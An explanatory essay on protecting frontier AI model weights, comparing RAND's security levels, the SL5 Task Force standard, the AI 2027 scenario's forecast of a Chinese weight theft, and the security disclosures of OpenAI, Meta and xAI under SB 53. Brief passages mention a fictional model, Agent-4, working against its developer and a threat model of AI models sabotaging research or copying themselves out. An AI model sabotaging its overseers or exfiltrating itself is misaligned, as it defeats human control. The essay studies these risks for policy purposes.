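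Repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance of theft. If a defence stops 95 percent of standard state operations, which surely counts as "most", and 20 such operations target it over several years, the chance that it stops all of them is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. (This assumes that the attempts are independent. In practice, both attackers and defenders learn from their failures.) *AI 2027* addresses this problem by adding a probability and a time limit to its own version of the levels.

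RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, the company's own use, the service customers use, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. These settings include models already on the market, which the narrow reading of "unreleased" in the state laws leaves out. But RAND defines a level as a property of "a system", and the developer decides where the system ends. It could truthfully claim SL3 for its main data centre while a research cluster elsewhere holds the same weights at SL2. The weights would then be only as well protected as the copy on the research cluster, so a claim is of little use unless it covers every copy.

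Whether protection is in place should be the easiest question to answer. A system at SL3 "can" thwart its attackers now, so a plan to reach SL3 next year does not qualify. Companies may still blur the difference, for the legitimate reason that RAND advises developers who must climb several levels quickly to start early on the slowest measures of the higher ones. A developer following this advice could advertise an SL4 feature while parts of SL2 remain unfinished.

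RAND did not intend the levels as a certification scheme, and nobody awards them. The benchmarks include tests by outsiders, but RAND does not say who should check the overall claim that a level has been met, so in practice that claim is the opinion of whoever makes it.

Two published estimates of AI companies' security levels omit which copies of the weights they cover and how anybody checked. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, a co-lead of the task force that later wrote a standard for SL5 put most leading developers at around the end of SL2 and the start of SL3, with a few perhaps beginning on SL4. The speaker presented this as a personal estimate and added that it was "not publicly stated anywhere". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. Both estimates are plausible, and both identify the attacker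 because RAND defines its levels that way, but each puts several companies under one grade.

### Why a complete checklist does not prove a level

Nevo and colleagues warn against using RAND's lists of security measures as a checklist, stating that the levels "are not meant to be used as a standard". They call the benchmarks preliminary and expect to correct them. Each list is their estimate of the minimum for its level, so a developer that lacks many of the measures is probably below that level, unless it has achieved the same goals in another way. A developer that has all of them could still have its weights stolen from one forgotten copy on a badly protected server.

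The experts' disagreements make the higher lists weaker evidence than the lower ones. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Two well-qualified assessors could therefore inspect the same data centre and reach very different verdicts.

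The benchmarks are also ageing. RAND marked seven of the 38 attacks as likely to change very rapidly, including all five that are specific to AI. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. RAND's attacker classes can account for this change because they are defined by comparison. For example, one person whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals is running an OC3 operation. The lists of security measures cannot adjust this way, so a system that deserved SL2 in 2024 might no longer stop a lone attacker with $10,000 and a good AI model, even if its developer has kept every control in place.

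A more general objection to security levels is that they reward companies for documenting compliance rather than for protecting the weights. Once a level has a list of requirements, managers can direct money to the items on it, and assessors can confirm that a policy exists and that staff follow it. Even if staff follow the policy perfectly, an attacker can exploit whatever it left out, and the certificate might make the company complacent. RAND partly concedes that an overly prescriptive framework can draw an organisation's attention away from its own weaknesses and towards a fixed set of requirements.

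In RAND's defence, each level is defined by reference to attackers, without a list. The benchmarks also require attempts to break the defences. At SL3 the outside team tests each independent layer separately, and the developer must count the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system. At SL4 the developer's own people and software keep trying to get the weights out. Frameworks without levels also have a problem, because each company decides for itself what good security means, and RAND found that these decisions can differ wildly. Since a theft could harm others as well as the company, leaving the decision to each company may not be acceptable.

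This reply is convincing up to about SL3, where a developer can hire people who resemble the attackers and see whether they get in. It gets weaker at higher levels. Nobody can hire a thousand specialists with a billion dollars and knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art to test a data centre, so assessors at SL5 have to rely largely on design, inspection and argument, which resemble paperwork more than a real attack does. This may be why RAND's definition of SL5 requires only that the claim be plausible.

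### Turning SL5 into requirements

The most detailed attempt to specify the top level is the Security Level 5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which has 43 controls in ten families. The task force, a non-profit group, published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it in June. It wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security leaders.

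The task force's document is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards body. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. A data centre operator that already uses the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would change. The document is not a government standard, and NIST has a separate project to write its own overlays for AI systems.

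The standard's chapter on security architecture makes RAND's general aims more concrete. RAND wanted to limit the data that can leave the machines holding the weights. The standard places those machines in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility, with a physical limit on the data crossing the enclave's boundary. The limit should prevent anyone from extracting the weights even if every other measure fails. When a developer needs to move more data between enclaves than the limit allows, it must carry the data on encrypted physical media.

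The standard also requires traffic between facilities to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, following a National Security Agency rule. This way, a hidden flaw in one supplier's product would not be enough to expose the traffic. For buildings, the standard draws on the specifications that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle classified material, including protection against signals that leak from electronic equipment. An inspector could check each of these requirements on site, which is harder with a phrase such as "extreme isolation".

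The task force put facilities, hardware and staffing first because they take years to arrange. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, which fits RAND's 2024 suggestion that the necessary measures might take about five years. A company that builds an ordinary data centre now cannot easily convert it to a shielded one if it later decides it needs SL5.

The standard also protects more than RAND's levels do. Its chapter on the *threat model* covers AI research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of the models, and it includes tampering and disruption as well as theft. It also treats a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider. "SL5" now has two meanings, so a developer that uses the term has to say whether it means RAND's or the task force's.

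Version 0.1 leaves much open, and the task force expects to refine it considerably. Each developer sets the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5 protection, so two companies could treat equally dangerous models differently. The building requirements depend on whether the developer is mainly worried about theft or also about sabotage and uncontrolled models. Some requirements come close to what only governments can do, and the task force acknowledges that companies may need government help to meet them. This version concentrates on work that must begin years ahead, so a developer could meet all 43 controls and still have to add measures that take less time to introduce.

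## Why do the authors of AI 2027 expect a state to steal a frontier model?

In *AI 2027*, China steals one of the leading American developer's best models ten months before that developer reaches the highest security level, in December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario, told Lawfare that each step of the story was their best guess at the most likely continuation. The theft is therefore a forecast, though the authors present the whole scenario as one of many possible futures.

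### The theft of Agent-2

AI 2027 calls its fictional American developer OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminal gangs and insiders. Chinese intelligence agencies think they could still steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one.

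In AI 2027, Chinese spies wait to steal a model until OpenBrain has Agent-2, in January 2027. Agent-2 triples the pace at which the company improves its AI methods. OpenBrain keeps the model for its own research, so the weights are "unreleased" on either reading of the California clause. The company shows Agent-2 to the government in February, and the president adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, but too late to stop the theft.

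In AI 2027, the attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers that run Agent-2. They work out the encryption keys from traces the computation leaves in the processor. Each server then sends out about 4 percent of the three-terabyte weights file in a couple of minutes, and the whole operation takes less than two hours. An AI model that monitors OpenBrain's traffic flags an odd transfer, but China gets the weights. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and their first priority is to prevent further thefts.

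The theft matters to the story mainly because it shortens America's lead. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027, when it is running its own version of Agent-2. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and they ask the company to stop using it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that a pause could give China the lead. AI 2027 then has two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races on. If nobody had stolen Agent-2, OpenBrain would presumably have had more time to find out what was wrong with Agent-4. In this argument, securing the weights gives a developer more time to be cautious, which is a different benefit from keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists.

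### The levels in the Security Forecast

The scenario's numbers for the theft come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, was then finishing a joint bachelor's and master's degree in computer science at Harvard. *Security Forecast* adapts RAND's security levels into five Weights Security Levels (WSLs). A developer is at a given WSL if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights in under two months.

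This definition is more precise than RAND's, but it is lenient about slow thefts, since a thief who needs three months to copy the weights doesn't count against the developer. That makes sense in the scenario, where a few months of AI progress equal years of ordinary research, but RAND's standard state operation lasts a year and its top-priority ones last several. The 95 percent also applies to a single attempt, so the chance of stopping every attempt falls as attempts are repeated, as it does with RAND's levels. With six independent attempts in a year, it would be about 74 percent.

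Dean made the following forecast for the leading American developer:

| Date | Level | Size of the weights | Copying speed a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | WSL2 | 4 terabytes | 1 terabyte a month |
| December 2026 | WSL3 | 8 terabytes | 2.5 terabytes a month |
| April 2027 | WSL3 | 10 terabytes | 5 terabytes a month |
| August 2027 | WSL4 | 8 terabytes | 4 terabytes a month |
| December 2027 | WSL5 | 5 terabytes | 2.5 terabytes a month |

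The weights shrink after April 2027 because Dean expects automated research to make models more efficient. From that month on, the copying speeds follow from his definition, since a thief with two months has to take half the file each month. The two earlier speeds are too low for this. At 2.5 terabytes a month, for example, copying eight terabytes would take more than three months. The scenario's Agent-2 is much smaller than the models in the table for the same period, so the theft looks easier than it would be with Dean's figures.

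Dean put the leading startups at WSL2 mainly because of the risk from insiders, though he thought Google might already be at WSL3. He assumed that around 1,000 employees at a leading startup worked with the weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. He saw little reason for companies to tighten security in 2025, when DeepSeek was giving away models close to the best American ones. In the scenario, models start to speed up AI research noticeably in 2026, which makes the American lead more valuable, so the companies accept the inconvenience of WSL3. The last two levels require government help, and Dean estimated that a top-priority national effort, prompted partly by the theft, would need about 12 months to get from WSL3 to WSL5.

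### Why outgoing traffic matters

For Dean, the main challenge of WSL3 is restricting the fast internet connections out of data centres. A short calculation shows why.

To copy five terabytes in 30 days, a thief would need to send about 1.9 megabytes a second, roughly the rate of one high-quality video stream. In the scenario, OpenBrain's data centre can send about 100 gigabytes a second, more than 50,000 times that rate. The slow leak would be very hard to spot in the data centre's ordinary traffic. A thief who could use the full capacity would have the file in about 50 seconds. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* likewise describes copying files of this size as trivial for someone with "unthrottled access".

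If the data centre can send out only one megabyte a second in total, the file takes about 58 days to leave, even if the thief uses the entire allowance. The staff would notice long before then that nothing else was getting out. The limit works against both hackers and insiders, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance how they will get in.

But a bandwidth limit also restricts answers to customers, which leave through the same connections. One megabyte a second carries only about 250,000 tokens a second, which may be plenty for a research site but is probably far too little for a popular service. A thief can also compress the weights. If the useful part is a tenth of the full size, as RAND advises developers to assume, the theft takes six days instead of 58. RAND's suggested limit for SL3, 1 percent of the weights per year, is much stricter than Dean's definition requires. For a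 five-terabyte model, it would allow about 1.6 kilobytes a second.

### What the polls can support

Dean drew partly on two anonymous polls of people at AI security workshops. The first took place in Berkeley in November 2024, and 27 of the 30 participants answered. Twenty-one agreed that a state will "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Seventeen agreed that no AI company will reach SL5 unless the government helps and the law requires or strongly encourages it, five were neutral and five disagreed.

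Dean treats the first result as a sign that current security is far from stopping states. It is some evidence for that, since the respondents had thought about the subject. But people who attend a workshop on AI security are more likely than most to worry about theft, and the sample of 27 is small. The 78 percent is the share who thought theft more likely than not, not an estimate of its probability. The statement also covered theft by any state from any frontier developer in the United States over about five years, so somebody could agree with it and still find a Chinese theft in February 2027 unlikely.

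The second poll, held online in January 2025, had just ten participants. On average, they gave a 41.5 percent chance that a data centre the size of Stargate, OpenAI's flagship project, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate because the scenario has faster AI progress and more government involvement than the participants may have assumed, and he settled on WSL5 by the end of 2027. The participants also gave a 32.8 percent chance that the government, on learning that China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills, would urgently bring security up to SL5 within six months, so Dean allowed 12 months.

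These adjustments are reasonable within the scenario, but they make the later levels depend on it, so those levels don't independently support it. A reader who doubts that AI will improve as fast as AI 2027 describes should also doubt that a developer will reach WSL5 in 2027. The forecast that companies will remain vulnerable to states until the government steps in depends much less on the scenario, and the first poll directly supports it.

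### Objections to the theft story

In AI 2027, China cannot imitate Agent-2 through distillation, because distillation requires sending prompts to a model and only OpenBrain's staff can use Agent-2. Chinese developers can already distill American models that are on the market, so China may not need to steal the weights of those models. If developers keep their most capable models to themselves for longer, as they do in the scenario, distillation becomes a worse substitute for theft, and theft becomes more attractive.

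China's shortage of chips limits what it gains from the theft but gives it little reason not to steal the model. In August 2027, DeepCent still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace.

AI 2027's forecast doesn't depend on the particular attack it describes. That attack needs an insider's credentials, a way to extract keys from hardware designed to protect them, and enough disguise to get the data out of 25 servers, and any of these could fail. But RAND listed 38 possible routes, and a company at SL3, as OpenBrain is, isn't expected to be able to stop a state. A state that had spent years placing spies in the company would probably find some way in.

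A harder objection is that China steals only once, even though it has prepared for years and Agent-3 would be more valuable than the model it stole. The reply is that OpenBrain quickly closes many of its fast outgoing connections, so another theft of the same kind would take more than three months, and American intelligence would have a good chance of noticing. China also has less to gain by then, because it is only a few months behind. This reply depends on the weights staying large. If developers got the same abilities from smaller models, or thieves got better at compression, the limits on outgoing connections would protect much less. AI 2027 may therefore be too optimistic about security after the first theft, which would strengthen its case for better protection.

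### The facts the forecast needs, and what SB 53 requires

Someone who wanted to apply Dean's forecast to a real developer would need five facts. SB 53 requires developers to publish none of them:

| Fact | Dean's assumption | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Current security level | WSL3 in December 2026 | Security practices, but no level |
| Planned level and date | WSL4 in August 2027, WSL5 in December 2027 | Nothing about plans to improve |
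| Size of the weights and limit on outgoing data | 8 terabytes in December 2026; a thief must copy 2.5 terabytes a month | No figures, although a developer may mention that it limits traffic |
| Staff who can reach the weights | About 1,000 at the end of 2024 | Practices against "internal parties", but no number |
| Government help | Decisive from 2027 | Nothing |

The clause comes closest on staff access, because a framework has to address theft by insiders. But Dean reasons that the number of such insiders largely determines whether a developer can get beyond WSL2.

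The missing information about plans may matter just as much, because the measures for SL4 and SL5 take years to put in place. Anthropic's chief executive predicted that human-level AI would arrive by 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, pointed out that the company had no plan for the security levels it would need if that happened, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. A developer without such a plan can still comply with the weight clause by describing what it does now.

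### Did the authors ask for this information?

The story in *AI 2027* depends heavily on security, but Kokotajlo's best-known proposal did not ask developers to disclose theirs. He and Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst, had disagreed about an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and set out what they could agree on in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted developers to announce when a model reaches a major new capability, to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and to publish their "safety cases", meaning their reasons for believing that a model won't cause a catastrophe. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers.

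None of these measures requires a developer to describe how it protects its weights, so SB 53 goes further than the proposal on this point. A safety case might include such a description if the developer thought a thief could cause the catastrophe, but Ball and Kokotajlo were mainly concerned with how the models themselves behave, and they would have allowed redactions. The first measure could even help a thief decide when to steal. In the scenario, China must choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for a better model, and it would learn from a public announcement when a better model exists. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested that a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company, which would reduce this risk somewhat.

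*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, is a recommendation in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists "forcing more transparency from AI labs" among the plan's main demands. Nearly all AI research would be public, including code and algorithms, while the weights would stay inside data centres able to withstand attacks by states. The research centres could send out only about one megabyte a second, and a public record would show everything that left.

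Readers would then know one of the five facts, the limit on outgoing data, and could repeat the calculation above. But the plan does not seem to require companies to publish a security level or the number of staff with access, and it assumes an agreement that lets the two governments check each other's data centres. It offers little to a legislator who wants to improve a disclosure law in one American state.

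### Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard

*AI 2040* proposes publishing algorithms, partly because its authors doubt that anyone can keep them secret. Dean had reached a similar view in 2025. His Secrets Security Levels are based on whether an attacker can get more than one kilobyte of the most important ten kilobytes a company has learned in the past month. Ten kilobytes is about three pages of text, and one kilobyte is a long paragraph. Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might buy that paragraph. He estimated that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his own figures of one kilobyte for secrets and two terabytes a month for weights differ by a factor of two billion. Limits on outgoing traffic can't stop a one-kilobyte leak.

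Dean forecast that around 2,000 employees would know important secrets at the end of 2026 and that about 20 of them, or 1 percent, would be leaking to China. He got this rate by doubling the share of spies among the top people on the Manhattan Project, which was roughly 0.5 percent. His table has the leading American company reaching the top security level for secrets in December 2027, but his text gives 2028.

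RAND's July 2026 report supports the general point with better evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, their term for these secrets. Six were not in RAND's earlier work on weights, including reading over somebody's shoulder and drawing an employee out in conversation. The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of the 44, such as exploiting exposed passwords or careless former employees, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They worried most about human intelligence, meaning the use of people as sources.

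A company can keep weights off laptops altogether, but it cannot keep ideas out of its researchers' heads. RAND therefore recommends compartments, so that no single employee knows everything. At the highest level, this means a ban on remote work, restrictions on travel and possibly living quarters on site. A company might reasonably choose strong protection for its weights and much weaker protection for its methods. (Confusingly, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also write "WSL", but they mean RAND's original levels, without Dean's probability and time limit.)

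Whether stolen weights or stolen methods do more damage depends on the thief. Weights can be used immediately, while a method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief who has those can use the method in every later model. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a steady supply of secrets could be worth more to China than one stolen model. SB 53's clause covers only weights, so a developer could truthfully describe excellent protection for its weights while foreign agents regularly read its research notes.

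### How the forecast has fared

*AI 2027* sets the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027, and the workshop's prediction runs to 2030, so both were still open in December 2026. The authors now expect slower progress. In July 2025 they made their median date for an AI system that can replace the best human programmers a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, compared with December 2027 in *AI 2027*. A theft worth the risk would presumably come later too, giving developers more time to prepare but also giving spies more time to get into position.

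Dean's early levels look about right, as far as outsiders can tell. He expected the leading developer to move from WSL2 to WSL3 during 2026. The two published estimates of companies' security mentioned earlier fit that forecast, but neither came with evidence or used Dean's definition, so they are only weak evidence that he was right.

December 2027 now looks too early for WSL5. The speaker in *Security* warned in 2025 that the field was not on track even to have the option of SL5, and the task force behind the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is aiming for 2028 or 2029. A crash government programme could speed this up, and Nevo has proposed one covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

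Most incidents in the public record differ from the state theft of frontier weights that Dean forecast. Besides the distillation campaigns, the speaker in *Security* cited a theft of secrets by a Chinese engineer at Google, who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. But a successful theft of weights might stay hidden. Dean's ten respondents gave a 46.9 percent chance that the American government would discover a state's theft of frontier weights within a month.

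## Can a security level be worked out from the controls that developers list?

OpenAI lists more than a dozen measures that protect its model weights, but it doesn't claim that they meet any of RAND's security levels. A reader might hope to work out the level by comparing OpenAI's list with the measures that RAND has published as its expectations for each level.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is a good test case because OpenAI identifies it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It also serves as a public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can adopt to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Two of the document's 20 pages cover security.

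### What OpenAI lists

OpenAI first describes its general security programme, which protects model weights, training data and customer data. It says the programme is "aligned with" four standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and "supported by" SOC 2 Type II evaluations, a kind of audit. It then lists layered controls for networks, devices and staff, tightly managed access, continuous monitoring, and independent assessments.

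The details are in a table of four rows, which OpenAI calls "non-exhaustive":

- To protect unreleased weights, OpenAI encrypts them in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access with measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity), approval by several people, and detailed logs. The buildings that house them have access controls and inspections.
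- Only authorised staff may use interfaces to the weights, and OpenAI regularly reviews this access. It limits the rate of access and monitors it, and it "may" monitor and log how staff are given access.
- Against insiders, OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors and watches for unusual activity. It runs models in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict outgoing connections by default.
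- To check its controls, OpenAI uses internal and external assessments, including simulated attacks, scans for software flaws, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. It also has a channel through which outsiders can report flaws, and an incident team that works "27/7/365", presumably a misprint.

OpenAI identifies no attackers other than insiders. It does not state a security level, how likely its defences are to hold, how many staff have access or how much data can leave its systems. The security pages have no marked redactions, so there is no sign that OpenAI removed such figures.

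OpenAI doesn't define "unreleased" either, but it probably uses the word for weights that nobody has published. The document's risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Since the framework is mainly about launched models, it would have little need for a row on "unreleased" weights if the word meant "not yet launched".

### Comparing the list with RAND's levels

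The table below compares OpenAI's controls with the nearest measures in RAND's benchmarks and gives the lowest level at which each measure appears. It omits staff training, scans for flaws and the reporting channel, which are ordinary good practice and don't help distinguish the higher levels.

| OpenAI's control | Nearest RAND measure | Lowest level | What OpenAI leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage and in transit | Encrypted weights | SL1 | Whether the keys are in a dedicated system (SL2) |
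| Multi-factor authentication | Second proof of identity at login | SL1 | Whether staff use physical security keys (SL2) |
| Detailed logging | Records of which account opened the weights | SL1 | Whether anybody can edit the records (at SL2, nobody can) |
| Access for authorised staff, with regular reviews | Access only for groups that need it | SL1 | How many people have access |
| Physical access controls and inspections | Sensible use of ordinary cloud services | Probably SL1 | Whether two people acting together could reach the machines (at SL4, they cannot) |
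| Continuous monitoring and incident response | Qualified people on call at all hours | SL2 | What the monitoring can detect |
| Simulated attacks by outsiders | An outside firm tries to break in | SL2 | Whether the testers start with staff credentials and full knowledge of the system (SL3) |
| Approval by several people | Several people approve each full copy | SL3 | Which actions need approval |
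| Rate limits on interfaces | Limits on how much data leaves | SL3 | Whether the limit applies to data or only to the number of requests |
| Screening of staff | Screening every six months for everyone with access | SL3 | How often OpenAI repeats it |
| Monitoring staff for unusual activity | Insider threat programme | SL3 | Whether the programme goes beyond monitoring |
| Sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections | Machines that let very little data out | SL3 | Which exceptions OpenAI allows |

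Five of the controls first appear at SL1, two at SL2 and five at SL3, so the list doesn't fit a single level. It suggests that OpenAI is above SL1, since a company with only the SL1 measures couldn't truthfully claim a round-the-clock incident team and attack tests by outsiders. But the five controls that might place OpenAI at SL3 are the ones it describes too vaguely to compare with RAND's measures.

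Two imaginary companies show how much this vagueness matters. At the first, which is at about SL2, 800 researchers can copy the weights between servers. Two managers approve each new member of this group, and the company screens people once, when it hires them. Its rate limit caps requests per minute, and researchers who find the sandbox inconvenient can ask for an exception.

At the other company, only 20 people can make a full copy, and a senior executive must approve each copy. Everybody else works through interfaces that together release less than 1 percent of the weights a year. The company repeats its screening every six months and allows no exceptions to the sandbox. It is close to SL3, but both companies could publish OpenAI's table word for word.

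OpenAI may have the SL4 measures that are missing from its list, because the list is non-exhaustive and a developer may prefer not to advertise its best defences. But OpenAI specifies encryption in storage and in transit without mentioning protection for the weights while a chip is computing with them, which RAND expects at SL4. A company that had all three protections would probably say so, so the omission is some evidence that OpenAI lacks the third.

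### What the audits check

OpenAI's certificates and audits involve outsiders, but they do not fill these gaps, because ISO 27001 and SOC 2 assess something different from RAND's levels.

ISO 27001 sets out how an organisation should manage information security. The organisation decides which parts of its business to cover, assesses its own risks, decides which it can accept, and chooses controls for the rest. It must compare its choices with a reference list of 93 controls and justify leaving any out. A certification body then audits whether the organisation does all this. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

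The certificate therefore attests that a company has an orderly way of dealing with the risks it has identified. A developer that worries only about criminals and one that prepares for foreign intelligence services can both earn it, because each sets its own goals. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether its certificate covers the research systems that hold unreleased weights or only the services it sells.

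OpenAI lists certification only for ISO 27001 and describes its programme as "aligned with" the other three standards. Those cover cloud services, personal data in public clouds, and privacy management, so they concern customers' data more than weight theft.

In a SOC 2 examination, a company describes its system and controls, and an accountant gives an opinion on them under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers how well the controls are designed as of a particular date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year.

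Suppose a developer requires two managers to approve every new account with access to the weights. The auditor might pick 25 accounts created during the audit period and check each for both approvals. If all 25 have them, the auditor would correctly find that the control worked. But an intelligence service could still have stolen the weights through an unknown software flaw, without ever requesting an account.

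The period in a Type II report is the time over which the auditor examined the controls. It differs from the duration in RAND's attacker classes and doesn't show how long the system could resist an attack. Companies usually share these reports only with customers and partners who agree to keep them confidential, so the public can't see which systems the auditor examined or which controls failed.

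The audits provide some evidence that the controls exist in practice, which matters because nobody certifies which of RAND's levels a developer meets. The simulated attacks come closer to answering RAND's question, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the results or the testers' time, budget and starting access. Its description could fit anything from a week-long test by two people to a six-month campaign by an elite team.

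### Asking Meta and xAI the same questions

Meta and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, publish less about their controls than OpenAI does, although xAI names more attackers. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from 7 April 2026, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. For all three companies, the table covers the six questions that a reader needs answered to understand a claimed security level.

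| | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 May 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| Identified as its SB 53 framework? | Yes | No | No; the December 2025 version claimed to comply with SB 53 |
| Which asset? | Model weights, including unreleased ones; training and customer data | Weights of frontier models | Model weights; user data |
| Which attacker? | Insiders | "Internal and external threat actors" | Non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored actors, in a separate goal |
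| What chance, and for how long? | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Which sites? | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| In place or planned? | In place | Basic controls in place; stronger ones once a model reaches a risk threshold | Controls in place; xAI "will maintain" the goal |
| Who checked? | Unnamed assessors and auditors | No outside check of weight security given | Unnamed SOC 2 auditors |
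| Redactions? | None marked | None marked; allowed in reports on individual models, with reasons | None marked |

None of the companies gives a chance of success or a duration. They also don't list their sites, so readers can't tell whether the same protection covers every copy of the weights.

Meta's security measures depend on how dangerous a model is. If launching a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta rates it "high" and introduces "heightened access controls" and other protections against tampering or theft. If merely continuing to develop the model could do so, Meta rates it "critical" and promises heightened access controls only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta doesn't attach this commercial condition to protecting less dangerous models.

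Meta is also unusually frank about why strict security is difficult. It considers tight limits on access to a critical model's weights "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a broader team needs to work with the model. RAND's experts argued about the same trade-off. Meta promises to continue developing a critical model only if its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

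Meta promises a "baseline of controls" against theft and tampering for the models it releases, but does not say what the controls are. It counts putting a closed model into its own products as a release, so a model can be released while its weights stay secret. This usage fits the narrower of the two readings of "unreleased" in SB 53, while OpenAI's document points towards the broader one. If read literally, Meta's promise might not cover models that it uses only internally, though Meta separately calls strong weight security "important" during the development of a dangerous model.

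Meta also considers state and non-state actors in its document's threat scenarios, but those scenarios mostly concern people who use a model to attack others. They don't answer the attacker question, because someone who could carry out a cyberattack with Meta's model couldn't necessarily steal its weights.

### How xAI's claim changed

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) came closer than any of the three current texts to stating what the company's security could achieve. It specified both an attacker and a result, describing xAI's standards as "sufficient to prevent" theft of critical model information by "a motivated non-state actor". The second phrase covers attackers from a determined amateur to a criminal syndicate, and arguably an employee acting alone. If xAI meant all of them, it was claiming roughly SL3.

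xAI removed the claim from the June version. It now promises to maintain, and review every year, a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its measures are "designed to protect against", including sophisticated non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored actors. The list of attackers is more ambitious than in December, but xAI doesn't publish the goal or claim that its defences are sufficient against any of these attackers.

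xAI lists the same controls for its weights in both versions: encryption, role-based access, and real-time monitoring. RAND expects measures like these at SL1 or SL2. In June, xAI added SOC 2 Type II evaluations and a reference to NIST's SP 800-171, a set of requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. A supplement, SP 800-172, adds protections against especially capable and persistent attackers, such as states. xAI doesn't mention it, although the company may use stronger measures than it lists.

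xAI may have made the change because it lost confidence in its earlier claim, because its lawyers thought the word "sufficient" too risky, or because it wanted to prepare for stronger attackers. The June document contains no justification, though SB 53 would allow xAI to publish one elsewhere.

### Other developers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers 12 companies' policies, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, and identifies the security of model weights as a common element. A policy on METR's list may not be the company's SB 53 framework, so readers who open a company's best-known safety policy may be looking at the wrong document. For example, the list includes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's California document is a separate text. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside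 its older policy.

### How much of the wording is standard

METR has also written a public-domain template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. It divides security into five groups: general measures, unreleased weights, access through interfaces, insider threats and assurance. The rows of OpenAI's table correspond to the last four, in the same order. The headings probably come from the EU's Code of Practice, which was METR's main source and which OpenAI's document also addresses, so OpenAI may not have used the template.

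Under these headings, METR suggests several commitments that are missing from OpenAI's document and would help a reader more than anything in its table. METR's imaginary developer tracks all copies of the weights "across all devices and locations" and prevents staff from copying them to devices it doesn't manage. The developer also defines a security goal that identifies the attackers, and promises to reach RAND's SL3 before developing a model with certain dangerous capabilities.

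In the November 2025 version of its template, which added SB 53 as a source, METR warned that it didn't believe the text was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

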